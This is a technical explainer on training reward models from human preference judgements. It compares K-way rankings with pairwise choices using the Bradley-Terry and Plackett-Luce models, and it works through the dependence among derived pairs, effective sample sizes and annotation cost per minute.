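# Ranking several responses at once for reward models: dependence among comparisons and annotation efficiency

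## How a ranking of several responses becomes training data for a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. The prompt is the text a user sends to a language model, such as a question or an instruction, and the response is what the language model writes back. Developers train reward models on the judgements of labellers (also called annotators), who compare responses and mark which they prefer. The trained reward model then scores responses in place of the labellers, covering far more than anyone could read, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

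Human judgements are expensive, so it matters what developers ask labellers to do with their time. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a contract worth about $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks, and counts it among the smaller ones. The simplest request is a pairwise choice, in which a labeller picks the better of two responses. A developer can also show K responses to the same prompt and ask for a K-way ranking, from best to worst. A ranking without ties settles the order of every pair in it, so it yields K(K−1)/2 derived pairs, which are comparisons the labeller wasn't asked to make separately. Five responses give ten derived pairs, and nine give 36.

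### From a choice to a score

A developer usually builds a reward model from an existing language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. The training program processes the labelled examples in groups called batches and changes the model's parameters once after each batch. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch. Too many epochs on too little data lead to overfitting, in which the model gets better at the examples it has already met and worse at new ones. Reward models are prone to this, so training for a single epoch is the most common practice, according to Lambert. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also stopped after one epoch to avoid overfitting in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

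Labellers supply choices and the reward model puts out scores, so training needs a rule that connects them. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B to depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 0.69 gives two thirds, and a lead of 1.39 gives four fifths. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so the scores have no natural zero.

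Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice. If the model assigned A a probability of two thirds, the loss is 0.41 when the labeller chooses A and 1.10 when the labeller chooses B. The correction to the score difference is proportional to the probability that the model assigned to the response the labeller did not choose, which is one third in the first case and two thirds in the second. A choice that the model already predicted with near certainty therefore changes the score difference very little.

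### From a ranking to a probability

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to rankings. It treats the labeller as choosing the best response from all K, then the best of those that remain, and so on down the list. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these successive choices. If the responses, from best to worst, have scores $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_K$, then

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \cdots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_{i+1}} + \cdots + e^{r_K}}$$

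With two responses, this formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The scores still have no natural zero, because adding 5 to every score multiplies each numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. The formula therefore doesn't support the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that models trained on whole rankings learn an absolute scale of reward.

Suppose a reward model currently scores response A at 1.39, B at 0.69 and C at 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 4, 2 and 1. A labeller ranks A first, B second and C third. Under Plackett-Luce, A is chosen first from the three with probability 4/(4+2+1), or 4/7. B is then chosen over C with probability 2/(2+1), or 2/3. C comes last because it is the only response left. The ranking has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, about 38%, and its loss is 0.97.

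The developer could instead split the ranking into its three derived pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each:

| Derived pair | Score difference | Bradley-Terry probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.69 | 2/3 | 0.41 |
| B over C | 0.69 | 2/3 | 0.41 |
| A over C | 1.39 | 4/5 | 0.22 |

Taken alone, each derived pair has the same probabilities as a direct pairwise choice. Three of the six possible orders put A above B: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. Their Plackett-Luce probabilities are 8/21, 4/21 and 2/21, which add up to 2/3, the Bradley-Terry probability in the table.

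The difference shows only when all three pairs are considered together. Three separate choices can contradict each other, with A over B, B over C and C over A. With the scores above, independent choices would form a cycle like this, in one direction or the other, in 8 cases out of 45, or about 18% of the time. A ranking never can, because if the labeller put A above B and B above C, then A is also above C, and the third row of the table adds no information. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training simulated robots from preferences, describes a ranking treated this way as "rank-broken", since the split keeps the data but discards the joint structure.

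### How developers have asked for judgements

OpenAI changed its collection format twice in three years. Ziegler and colleagues, who fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles, showed labellers four responses and asked only for the best, because early trials had found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. They showed four responses rather than two so that a labeller could "amortize the cost of reading and understanding the prompt". Their loss is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce product (4/7 in the example above, if there were only three responses) and does not depend on the order of the losing responses. The choice was hard even for the researchers, who agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on four-way tasks, where guessing would give 25%.

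A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of responses shown at once to two. Labellers picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and the team trained the reward model on these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. They released 64,832 such comparisons. Their summaries were much better than those of Ziegler and colleagues, but the team also used larger models, sent out the work in large batches and trained its labellers far more closely, so the results can't isolate the effect of using pairs.

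In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses "to speed up comparison collection". They stated this as an aim, not a measured result. The team hired about 40 contractors and had some 33,000 training prompts for the reward model. If each prompt received one ranking, the dataset contained between 198,000 derived pairs (all rankings of four) and 1.19 million (all rankings of nine). The team also found that comparisons within one labelling task were so correlated that the reward model overfitted when they were shuffled into a single dataset, a warning that prompted much of the later discussion.

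These three papers are now between four and seven years old, and long rankings did not become the norm. Lambert calls a relative scale the most common way to collect preferences, typically one running from "A much better" to "B much better". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses this format, with two responses side by side and a five-point scale. The 2019 format is also still in use. For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 3,603 annotators in five countries to choose their favourite of four responses (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). They note that preference datasets typically offer at most four. Other teams mix formats. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each response for qualities such as factual grounding and safety, then compare responses side by side.

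People still produce rankings, though not always for a reward model. *PRISM-X* (2026) fits Plackett-Luce to participants' rankings of competing language models to find out which model they like best. Some rankings now come from language models instead of people. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had language models rank the candidate responses and fitted a reward model to the result. The argument that long rankings save labour applies to human labellers, since a machine's ranking takes up nobody's reading time.

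### Information per minute

The useful measure for a developer is the amount of usable information per minute of annotator time. Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators between 28 and 90 dollars an hour, depending on country and education, or roughly 50 cents to 1.50 dollars a minute.

The numerator of the ratio is harder to measure, and the published counts don't help much because authors count different things. Zhang and colleagues report 233,319 comparisons, where each comparison is one choice out of four responses. Each choice puts the winner above three other responses, so counting the derived pairs would give 699,957 comparisons for the same annotation work.

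Counting derived pairs also overstates how much information a ranking carries, and the error gets worse as the list grows. *Beyond Labels* (2026), a paper on richer questions for human annotators, measures queries in bits, where one bit is the most that a single yes-or-no answer can carry. A ranking of four responses has 24 possible orders, so it carries at most 4.6 bits but produces six derived pairs. A ranking of nine has 362,880 possible orders, so it carries at most 18.5 bits but produces 36 derived pairs. Even if the labeller never makes a mistake, a ranking of nine can therefore carry at most about half the information that 36 separate answers could.

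Bits give only an upper bound, however. A reward model needs good estimates of the scores, so the better unit is the effective number of comparisons, meaning the number of independent pairwise choices that would estimate the scores as precisely as the data at hand. Pairwise choices are themselves noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

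A ranking is more efficient than separate pairwise choices if the time it takes, divided by the time of one pairwise choice, is smaller than its effective number of comparisons. Suppose a pairwise choice takes two minutes, a ranking of five responses takes twelve, and the ranking is worth five independent choices. The ranking then yields 0.42 effective comparisons a minute, while separate choices yield 0.5. Someone who counted all ten derived pairs would get 0.83 a minute for the ranking and conclude that it was much more efficient.

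A ranking can be compared with two quite different baselines of independent choices. The first is separate choices on the same responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses this baseline when it argues for rankings on the ground that ordering five responses is faster than labelling all ten pairs independently. That is very plausible, because ten separate tasks present the prompt ten times and each response four times, while a ranking presents everything once (though the labeller may well reread). But few developers face this choice, since someone with the budget for ten pairwise choices has no particular reason to use all ten on the same five responses.

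The second baseline is separate choices on fresh prompts: ten prompts, two responses to each, one choice per prompt. The labeller has more new text to read than in a ranking and has to understand a new prompt for each choice. But the reward model trains on ten prompts instead of one. This could matter a great deal, because the model will have to score responses to prompts that no labeller saw, and judgements on the same prompt tend to provide similar information (an effect called prompt clustering). A ranking of five responses can easily be a better use of a labeller's time than ten separate choices between the same responses, but a worse use than choices on fresh prompts.

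## How far comparisons from one ranking repeat each other

Pairs derived from one ranking repeat each other because they share one labeller's impressions of the responses, including any mistaken ones. If a labeller ranking five responses overlooks a factual error in one and puts that response first, the mistake affects four of the ten derived pairs, those that include this response. If four different labellers had each compared it with one of the others, one labeller's oversight would have affected only one comparison.

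The previous section described Plackett-Luce as a series of choices. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, define the same model in terms of the labeller's hidden impressions. The impression of each response is its true score plus a random error, and the labeller ranks the responses by these impressions. The errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. (The difference between two Gumbel errors follows the logistic curve, so with two responses the model is Bradley-Terry.) Each response gets one error per ranking, and that error enters all K−1 of its comparisons. When the labeller compares pairs separately, each comparison has new errors.

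Statisticians usually assume that comparisons are independent. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) calls this a standard simplification and lists several RLHF algorithms that rely on it. It justifies the assumption by arguing that comparisons typically come from different people or different times. Pairs derived from one ranking come from the same person at the same time, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

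### Rankings can't contain contradictions

Four responses form six pairs. If a labeller judges each pair separately, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of answers, but only 24 correspond to a ranking. The other 40 contain at least one contradictory cycle. A labeller who tossed a coin for every pair would give consistent answers 37.5% of the time with four responses, and about once in 189,000 attempts with nine. If the labeller instead ranked the responses at random, the implied comparisons would always be consistent. The consistency of a ranking is therefore no evidence that the labeller read the responses carefully.

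Separate choices do allow such a check. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), a review of the statistics of dependent comparisons, describes a study in which wiring experts judged which of two scenarios was more likely to cause a wire failure in an aircraft. The researchers used the consistency of the answers to assess the experts' reliability. Cycles aren't always mistakes, though. Cattelan notes that people can be systematically inconsistent when the objects differ in several respects and a different respect matters in each comparison. A labeller might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity. A ranking forces the labeller to resolve this conflict, so the developer can't see that it existed.

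The missing patterns also explain the ceiling, mentioned earlier, of log₂(K!) bits of information in a ranking, since K responses have only K! possible orders. The same limit applies to sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. A perfectly consistent labeller can always sort four responses with five comparisons, and nine with nineteen. The remaining comparisons, one for four responses and seventeen for nine, follow by deduction.

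A ranking of three responses carries the maximum of 2.6 bits only if every order is equally likely beforehand. In the earlier example with scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, some orders are much more likely than others, and the ranking carries 2.2 bits on average. More bits don't necessarily make a ranking more useful to the developer, since evenly matched responses reach the maximum even though their order is pure chance. How precisely a ranking determines the scores depends on how the errors in the derived pairs are related.

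### The correlation between two derived pairs

If one ranking contains three evenly matched responses, A, B and C, then A has probability 1/2 of beating B and probability 1/2 of beating C. A beats both exactly when it is the best of the three, which happens with probability 1/3. If the two results were independent, that probability would be 1/4.

Score each comparison as 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. The covariance of the two results is the probability that A wins both, minus the product of the separate probabilities, or 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Each result has a variance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The correlation is therefore

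$$\frac{1/3 - 1/4}{1/4} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The correlation is 1/3 for any errors, not just Gumbel errors, as long as they are independent, have the same distribution for every response and produce no ties. It becomes −1/3 if one comparison is coded as 1 when A wins and the other as 1 when A loses.

Comparisons with no response in common are uncorrelated, because whether A beats B depends on the errors for A and B, and whether C beats D depends on the errors for C and D. A ranking of nine responses therefore contains four independent comparisons, formed by pairing eight of the responses and ignoring the ninth.

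A correlation of 1/3 adds up over the many pairs derived from one ranking. In a ranking of nine evenly matched responses, each response takes part in eight derived pairs. If those comparisons were independent, the variance of a response's win count would be 8 × 1/4 = 2. But in a ranking, every win count from zero to eight is equally likely, so the variance is 6.7, more than three times as large.

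The calculation also assumes that the labeller's errors on different responses are unrelated, which is false when two responses are nearly the same. If B and C are almost word for word identical, a labeller who prefers A to B will almost certainly prefer A to C, so the correlation between these comparisons is close to 1 and the second adds almost no information. Such near-duplicates probably occur fairly often when a developer samples all the responses from one language model.

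Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that pairwise choices cannot reveal such relationships, however many the developer collects. In the example, each response wins half of its pairwise comparisons whether or not B and C are copies. Choosing the best of three does reveal the relationship, because A wins about half the time if B and C are copies, instead of a third. They show that three-way choices are enough to recover all the correlations in their model. The dependence within a joint judgement is therefore partly useful, but a standard reward model can't use it, because Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce both assume that the odds between two responses don't depend on which other responses are offered.

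### The effective number of comparisons in a ranking

The effective number of comparisons in a full ranking of evenly matched responses can be calculated from Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. Doubling the information halves the variance of the best estimate in large samples. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, describe each choice in a Plackett-Luce ranking as independent given the responses that remain, so the information from successive choices can be added.

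When a labeller picks the best of several responses, the information about any one response's score is p(1−p), where p is the probability that the labeller picks it. In a pairwise choice between evenly matched responses, p is 1/2, so the information is 1/4 for each response and 1/2 in total. In a choice from m evenly matched responses, p is 1/m. The total over all m responses is

$$m \times \frac{1}{m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

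Dividing by the 1/2 from a pairwise choice gives 2 − 2/m. Picking the best of three is therefore worth 1.33 pairwise choices, and picking the best of four is worth 1.5. Even picking the best of a thousand is worth slightly less than two. (Comparing totals is legitimate here because evenly matched responses share the information equally.)

A full ranking consists of a choice from K, then from K−1, and so on down to 2. Its effective number of comparisons is the sum

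$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\left(2 - \frac{2}{m}\right) = 2(K - H_K), \qquad H_K = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{K}$$

| Responses ranked | Derived pairs | Ceiling in bits | Effective number of comparisons | Effective number per derived pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.33 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.83 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.43 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 0.34 |

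The case of three responses is small enough to check by hand, without the shortcut of adding up choices. Give B and C a score of zero and let A's score vary around zero. Fisher information is the average squared rate at which the logarithm of an outcome's probability changes with the score. The probability that A comes first is $e^{r}/(e^{r}+2)$, where r is A's score, and at r = 0 its logarithm changes at a rate of 2/3. The rates for second and third place are 1/6 and −5/6. The three places are equally likely, so the information about A's score is

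$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{4}{9} + \frac{1}{36} + \frac{25}{36}\right) = \frac{7}{18}$$

Three separate comparisons of the same responses would include A twice, giving information of 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. The ranking provides 7/9 of that, so it is equivalent to 7/9 × 3 = 2.33 separate comparisons, as in the table.

Under the formula, each extra response in a list adds just under two effective comparisons. For example, adding a ninth response to a ranking of eight adds eight derived pairs but only 1.8 effective comparisons. By the previous section's standard, ranking five responses is better than making separate pairwise choices if it takes less than 5.4 times as long as one pairwise choice.

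The formula also gives the published datasets a smaller effective size than their number of derived pairs. If the responses had been evenly matched, the rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model would have been equivalent to between 127,000 and 407,000 independent choices, compared with 198,000 to 1.19 million derived pairs. On the same assumption, the best-of-four choices in the Community Alignment dataset are equivalent to about 350,000 pairwise choices, half the number of derived pairs.

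### Published versions of the calculation

Hajek and colleagues published an equivalent result in 2014. They derived a lower bound on the error of any unbiased estimator of the scores of many items when each user ranks only a few. The bound contains the factor 1 − H_K/K, which is the information per item shown to a user when all the items are equally good. Multiplying this factor by K gives the information in the whole ranking, K − H_K, and dividing that by 1/2, the information in one pairwise choice, gives 2(K − H_K).

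Their version is useful because it counts the responses a labeller has to read. The factor is 0.25 for a pair, 0.48 for a ranking of four and 0.69 for a ranking of nine, and it approaches 1 for very long lists. If a labeller reads 36 responses, 18 pairwise choices are worth 18 comparisons, while four rankings of nine are worth 49. Long rankings therefore have the greatest advantage when reading takes nearly all the time and ordering takes very little, and when labellers judge each response as accurately in a list of nine as in a pair.

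Hajek and colleagues tested the prediction by simulation. They generated rankings of 1,024 items, divided them into rankings of smaller groups, and estimated the scores from these, keeping the total number of item appearances the same. Using pairs instead of full rankings multiplied the squared error by about four when the items were equally good, as the formula implies, and by about six when the scores were spread evenly between −2 and 2. However, the simulated users followed Plackett-Luce exactly, and 1,024 is far more responses than anyone would rank in practice.

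Older work on rankings of three items shows how much the effective number of comparisons depends on how labellers rank. *The rank analysis of triple comparisons* (1957), a Virginia Tech dissertation, considered four ways of extending Bradley-Terry to triples. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, discusses two such models. One, from Bradley and Terry (1952), is Plackett-Luce for three items. The other, from Pendergrass and Bradley (1960), makes the probability of the order A, B, C proportional to $w_A^2\,w_B$, where $w$ is the exponential of a response's score.

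The Pendergrass-Bradley formula gives the probability of each consistent order when a labeller makes three separate pairwise choices, with new impressions each time, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. When the responses are evenly matched, the Fisher information about each score is 2/3 under this model, compared with 7/18 under Plackett-Luce. A ranking of three would then be worth four independent comparisons under the Pendergrass-Bradley model, more than the three pairs it contains.

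The extra information comes from extra work by the labeller. A quarter of the attempts end in a cycle, so the labeller makes 4/3 attempts on average, with three choices in each. A ranking therefore takes four choices on average and gives as much information as four comparisons, so it has no advantage per choice.

Real labellers probably fall between the two models. One who reads each response once and sorts by overall impression is close to Plackett-Luce, while one who rereads pairs that seem out of order is closer to Pendergrass and Bradley's 1960 model. According to Bradley, Park applied the 1960 model to experimental data in 1961 and found that it fitted well and gave estimates that agreed with those from companion experiments on pairs. So 2.33 is a sensible default for three responses, but not a hard upper limit. It suits developers because Plackett-Luce agrees with the Bradley-Terry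 model that most reward models use for pairs, while the Pendergrass-Bradley model doesn't. With the earlier scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, the Pendergrass-Bradley model predicts that a labeller will rank A above B in 70% of triples but prefer A in only 67% of direct choices between the two.

### Responses of unequal quality

Responses to the same prompt are rarely evenly matched. The information from a pairwise choice is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability that one response is chosen over the other. It is largest at p = 1/2 and falls towards zero as the result becomes predictable. A choice that goes one way 95% of the time gives only 19% as much information as an even one.

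Suppose A would beat B 95% of the time and B would beat C 95% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, A then beats C 99.7% of the time. Adding up the information about the three scores and expressing it in evenly matched pairwise choices gives the following totals. (They are a rough summary, since unequal responses don't share the information equally and some score differences are easier to estimate than others.)

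| Three responses | One ranking | Three separate choices | Ranking as a share of separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 2.33 | 3.00 | 78% |
| Scores 1.39, 0.69 and 0 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 81% |
| Each beats the next 95% of the time | 0.38 | 0.39 | 97% |

As the gaps in quality widen, the repetition disappears. The ranking then gives almost as much information as the three separate choices, because nearly all the information is in the two comparisons between neighbours, and the result of comparing A with C is predictable in either format. This probably also explains the sixfold difference in the simulation by Hajek and colleagues, where pairs were drawn at random from items of unequal quality and many must have had a predictable winner.

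But clearly separated responses also provide much less information in total. Three of them give less than half as much as one comparison between two evenly matched responses, however the developer asks about them. In the extreme case, one item is so much better than the others that it always comes first, and no amount of data can show how much better it is. Hajek and colleagues restrict the range of scores in their theory for this reason.

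If a developer chooses similar responses, each comparison is more informative, but the comparisons within a ranking repeat each other more. The gain in information is much larger than the loss from repetition. In the table, the ranking of evenly matched responses has the highest value despite having the lowest share in the last column.

All these figures assume that each response has its own score, estimated separately. A reward model computes scores from the text, so training it on a judgement of one response also changes its predictions for others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a simplified version in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. A comparison then provides information about the weights only through the difference between the two responses'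 features. The difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. Nine responses therefore have 36 pairs but at most eight independent differences, whether the labeller ranks them or makes 36 separate choices. The effective number of comparisons accounts for shared errors in the labeller's judgements but not for the overlap among feature differences, which only new responses or prompts can reduce.

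### When the labeller's taste persists

The baseline of separate choices has so far assumed that the labeller makes each choice independently, but people have lasting preferences. Cattelan says that choices are independent if each comes from a different judge, but that several choices by the same judge will probably be dependent.

Her main example is a survey of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six universities in pairs as places to spend a term abroad. Students with good Italian were much more likely to choose Milan. The effect was about as large as the overall gap in popularity between London, the favourite, and Stockholm, the least popular. Milan appears in five of the fifteen pairs, and a student's Italian affects all five. Spreading the questions over several weeks wouldn't make the five answers independent, because the student's Italian would still affect each one. In the same way,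 a labeller who likes short answers will favour the short response in every comparison that includes it.

Takane's 1989 model, which Cattelan's review covers, allows for both cases. The judge has one impression of each response, shared by all the comparisons that include it, and each comparison also has its own error. Without these separate errors, the judge's choices are exactly those of a ranking, and two comparisons that share an evenly matched response correlate at 1/3. If the shared impressions and the separate errors contribute equally to the variance, the correlation is 0.16 (for normally distributed errors). It approaches zero as the separate errors become dominant.

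Suppose the developer wants scores that reflect the average taste of many people, and one labeller's taste is so stable that they always answer the same question the same way. If that labeller made ten separate choices among five responses, the choices would reproduce their ranking and be worth 5.4 comparisons instead of ten. The ranking would therefore be as informative as the separate choices. The dependence comes from relying on one labeller, so the remedy is to use more labellers.

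People aren't that stable, however. In the retest mentioned earlier, participants repeated their choice only 68% of the time. Under a normal model, this implies that about half the variance in their judgements persisted, including real differences in quality as well as personal taste. The retest was small, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that people make a good deal of new error when they judge a response again. It also suggests that separate choices by one person provide more information than a ranking of the same responses, though less than choices by different people.

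Asking one person the same question repeatedly can also provide information that single answers from any number of people would not. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to find the option with the highest average score when users disagree. Suppose 60% of users score A two points above B, and the other 40% score B four points above A. B's average is higher by 0.4 points. But if each user chooses once, A wins about 54% of the time, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out, so a strong preference produces only slightly more wins than a moderate one. Asking more users once each only strengthens the evidence for the wrong option. Asking the same user about the same pair several times shows how strong the preference is, and the number of repetitions required grows only slowly as the gap between the averages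 shrinks.

Aiyer and Shao point out that public data rarely allow this. An early dataset from the comparison website LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. A ranking doesn't provide repeated judgments of the same pair either, since it orders each pair only once.

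## What is lost when a ranking is split into pairs

The effective numbers in the previous section assume that the developer trains on each ranking as a whole, using its Plackett-Luce probability. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues instead applied the Bradley-Terry loss to each derived pair. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the two losses for one ranking are

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + \cdots + e^{r_K}}, \qquad L_{\text{split}} = \sum_{i<j} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}\right)$$

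The split loss treats the derived pairs as if they came from separate tasks. As a result, the scores might converge to the wrong values however many rankings the developer collects, or they might converge to the right values but vary more around them when data are limited.

### Why the split pairs still give the right scores

If rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, training on the split pairs still leads to the correct scores. Training stops when each response's number of wins equals the number the model predicts. Han and Xu express the same condition in terms of ranks, requiring each response's average predicted rank to equal its average observed rank. The true scores meet this condition on average because every derived pair, taken alone, has exactly its Bradley-Terry probability. Dependence among the pairs changes how much the win count varies but not its average, because the expected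 number of wins in eight comparisons is the sum of the eight win probabilities even if the results are correlated.

Han and Xu prove that scores fitted to the split pairs converge to the true scores as the number of items grows, as long as the true scores stay within a fixed range and the rankings link the items together well enough.

The argument relies on using all the derived pairs. In the example from the first section, with scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, a developer might drop "A over C" as redundant and keep only neighbouring pairs from every ranking. A and C would then be compared only when B wasn't between them, which excludes the most common order, A-B-C. A would win 73% of the remaining comparisons with C instead of the true 80%, and more data wouldn't correct the error.

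*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) reports that splitting complete rankings into pairs works about as well as fitting them whole, but that splitting partial rankings can lead to the wrong scores. One safe method is to pair each response the labeller picked with every response still unranked at that point, which *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) calls a position-k breaking. Under Plackett-Luce, the odds that the labeller picks A rather than B at any step depend only on the scores of A and B, so these pairs are unbiased even if the labeller stops early.

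### The sandwich variance

Statisticians call this kind of split loss a composite likelihood. It combines the probabilities of several simple events as if they were independent, usually because the joint probability is hard to compute. Reid (2012), in *Composite Likelihood*, writes the general form as a weighted sum of log-probabilities and lists other names for the idea, including pseudo-likelihood in spatial modelling and quasi-likelihood in econometrics. Varin, Reid and Firth (2011), in *An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods*, survey the theory, including how much precision these methods lose and how well they work when the model is wrong.

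The precision of a fit depends on two quantities. One is the curvature of the loss, H, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the scores move away from their best values. The other is the variance of the gradient, J, which measures how strongly chance in the labellers' answers pulls the scores off course. For a correct likelihood the two are equal, and the variance of the estimated scores is simply 1/H. For a composite likelihood they differ, and the variance is

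$$H^{-1} J H^{-1}$$

This is the sandwich variance, named after the way J sits between two copies of H.

For evenly matched responses, the calculation needs only the win counts. The previous section worked out their variance for a ranking of nine. For a ranking of K responses, independent results would give a variance of (K−1)/4, and the correlation of 1/3 between them raises it to

$$\frac{K-1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{3}\right) = \frac{K-1}{4} \times \frac{K+1}{3}$$

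J is therefore (K+1)/3 times H, and the variance of the scores is (K+1)/3 times what independent comparisons would give. Dividing the number of derived pairs by this factor gives the effective number of comparisons for the split fit:

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2} \div \frac{K+1}{3} = \frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

| Responses ranked | Derived pairs | Effective number, split fit | Effective number, full fit | Split as a share of full | True variance ÷ naive variance |
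|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 96% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.60 | 3.83 | 94% | 1.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.00 | 5.43 | 92% | 2.00 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 88% | 3.33 |

For very long lists, the share of information kept after splitting falls towards 75%, so under these assumptions splitting never loses more than a quarter of the information. The loss is much the same when the responses are moderately unequal. With scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, a ranking of three gives as much information as 1.88 comparisons when split and 1.96 when fitted whole, so splitting again keeps 96%.

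False confidence is a much bigger problem. Someone who treats the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses as independent overstates the information more than threefold. A nominal 95% confidence interval for a score would then contain the true value only about 72% of the time (87% for rankings of four). Ordinary reward model training doesn't produce confidence intervals, so many developers would never notice. The error matters when they use uncertainty estimates, for example to choose which responses to send to labellers next or to decide when they have enough data.

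Simulations by Han and Xu support these figures. One simulation generated 5,800 rankings of five items each from a pool of 200 whose scores lay between −0.5 and 0.5. The estimated scores had a standard deviation of 0.146 for the full fit and 0.153 for the split fit. Squaring the ratio gives a relative precision of 91%, close to the 92% in the table. Confidence intervals based on the sandwich variance contained the true score 94.6% of the time, against a target of 95%. Using only the first choice from each ranking was much less precise than splitting, with a standard deviation of 0.279. In a related set of simulations, the split fit had a smaller maximum error than the full fit in about one run in five, so random variation in a single dataset can easily hide the difference between them.

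### Where the missing information is

The split fit loses precision because it gives every step in the ranking equal weight, with each move up one place adding one win. The full fit gives more weight to steps near the bottom. When four responses have equal scores, the gradient of the Plackett-Luce log-probability is +0.75 for the response in first place, +0.42 for second, −0.08 for third and −1.08 for fourth. The step between third and fourth is three times as large as that between first and second. In a ranking of nine, the last step is eight times as large as the first.

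Last place is stronger evidence of a low score than first place is of a high one, because the Gumbel errors have a long upper tail and a short lower one. Luck can make a mediocre response seem excellent, but it rarely makes one seem terrible.

A developer can recover the lost information and still use pairs by weighting each pair by 2/m, where m is the number of responses still unranked when the labeller placed the better of the two. In a ranking of four, the three pairs that include the top response get a weight of 1/2, the next two get 2/3, and the last gets 1. When the scores are equal, these weights make the gradient identical to that of the full fit. The weights in a ranking add up to 2(K−H_K), its effective number of comparisons. So for evenly matched responses, the loss of precision comes from weighting the pairs equally rather than from splitting the ranking.

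### What the theory of reward models adds

These calculations give each response its own score. Zhu and colleagues instead compare the two fits for the linear reward model from the previous section, where training only finds the weights of d fixed features. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model, while the InstructGPT team could also adjust the layers below.

Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the error of the full fit after n rankings. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the bound holds with probability 1−δ and has the form

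$$\text{error} \le C \sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2\, n}}$$

The error here is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences, averaged over all the derived pairs in the dataset. C is a constant, and γ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible scores widens. Theorem 4.2 gives a bound of the same form for the split fit, but without the factor K⁴ and with a slightly different definition of γ.

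Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so a larger bound doesn't necessarily mean a larger error. The bound for the full fit grows about fivefold when the rankings go from four responses to nine, although the labellers have provided more information. The bound for the split fit doesn't contain K, so it shows no benefit from longer rankings either. Zhu and colleagues say that the dependence on K in their bound is probably loose, and they attribute the apparent advantage of the split fit to that looseness. They were mainly interested in small values of K, where a loose factor matters little, because people struggle to compare many items at once.

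Theorem 4.3 is more useful for comparing the full and split fits. It gives the exact variance of each in large samples, which for the split fit is a sandwich variance. General theory then implies that the full fit is at least as precise as the split fit. The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, because that depends on the scores and features.

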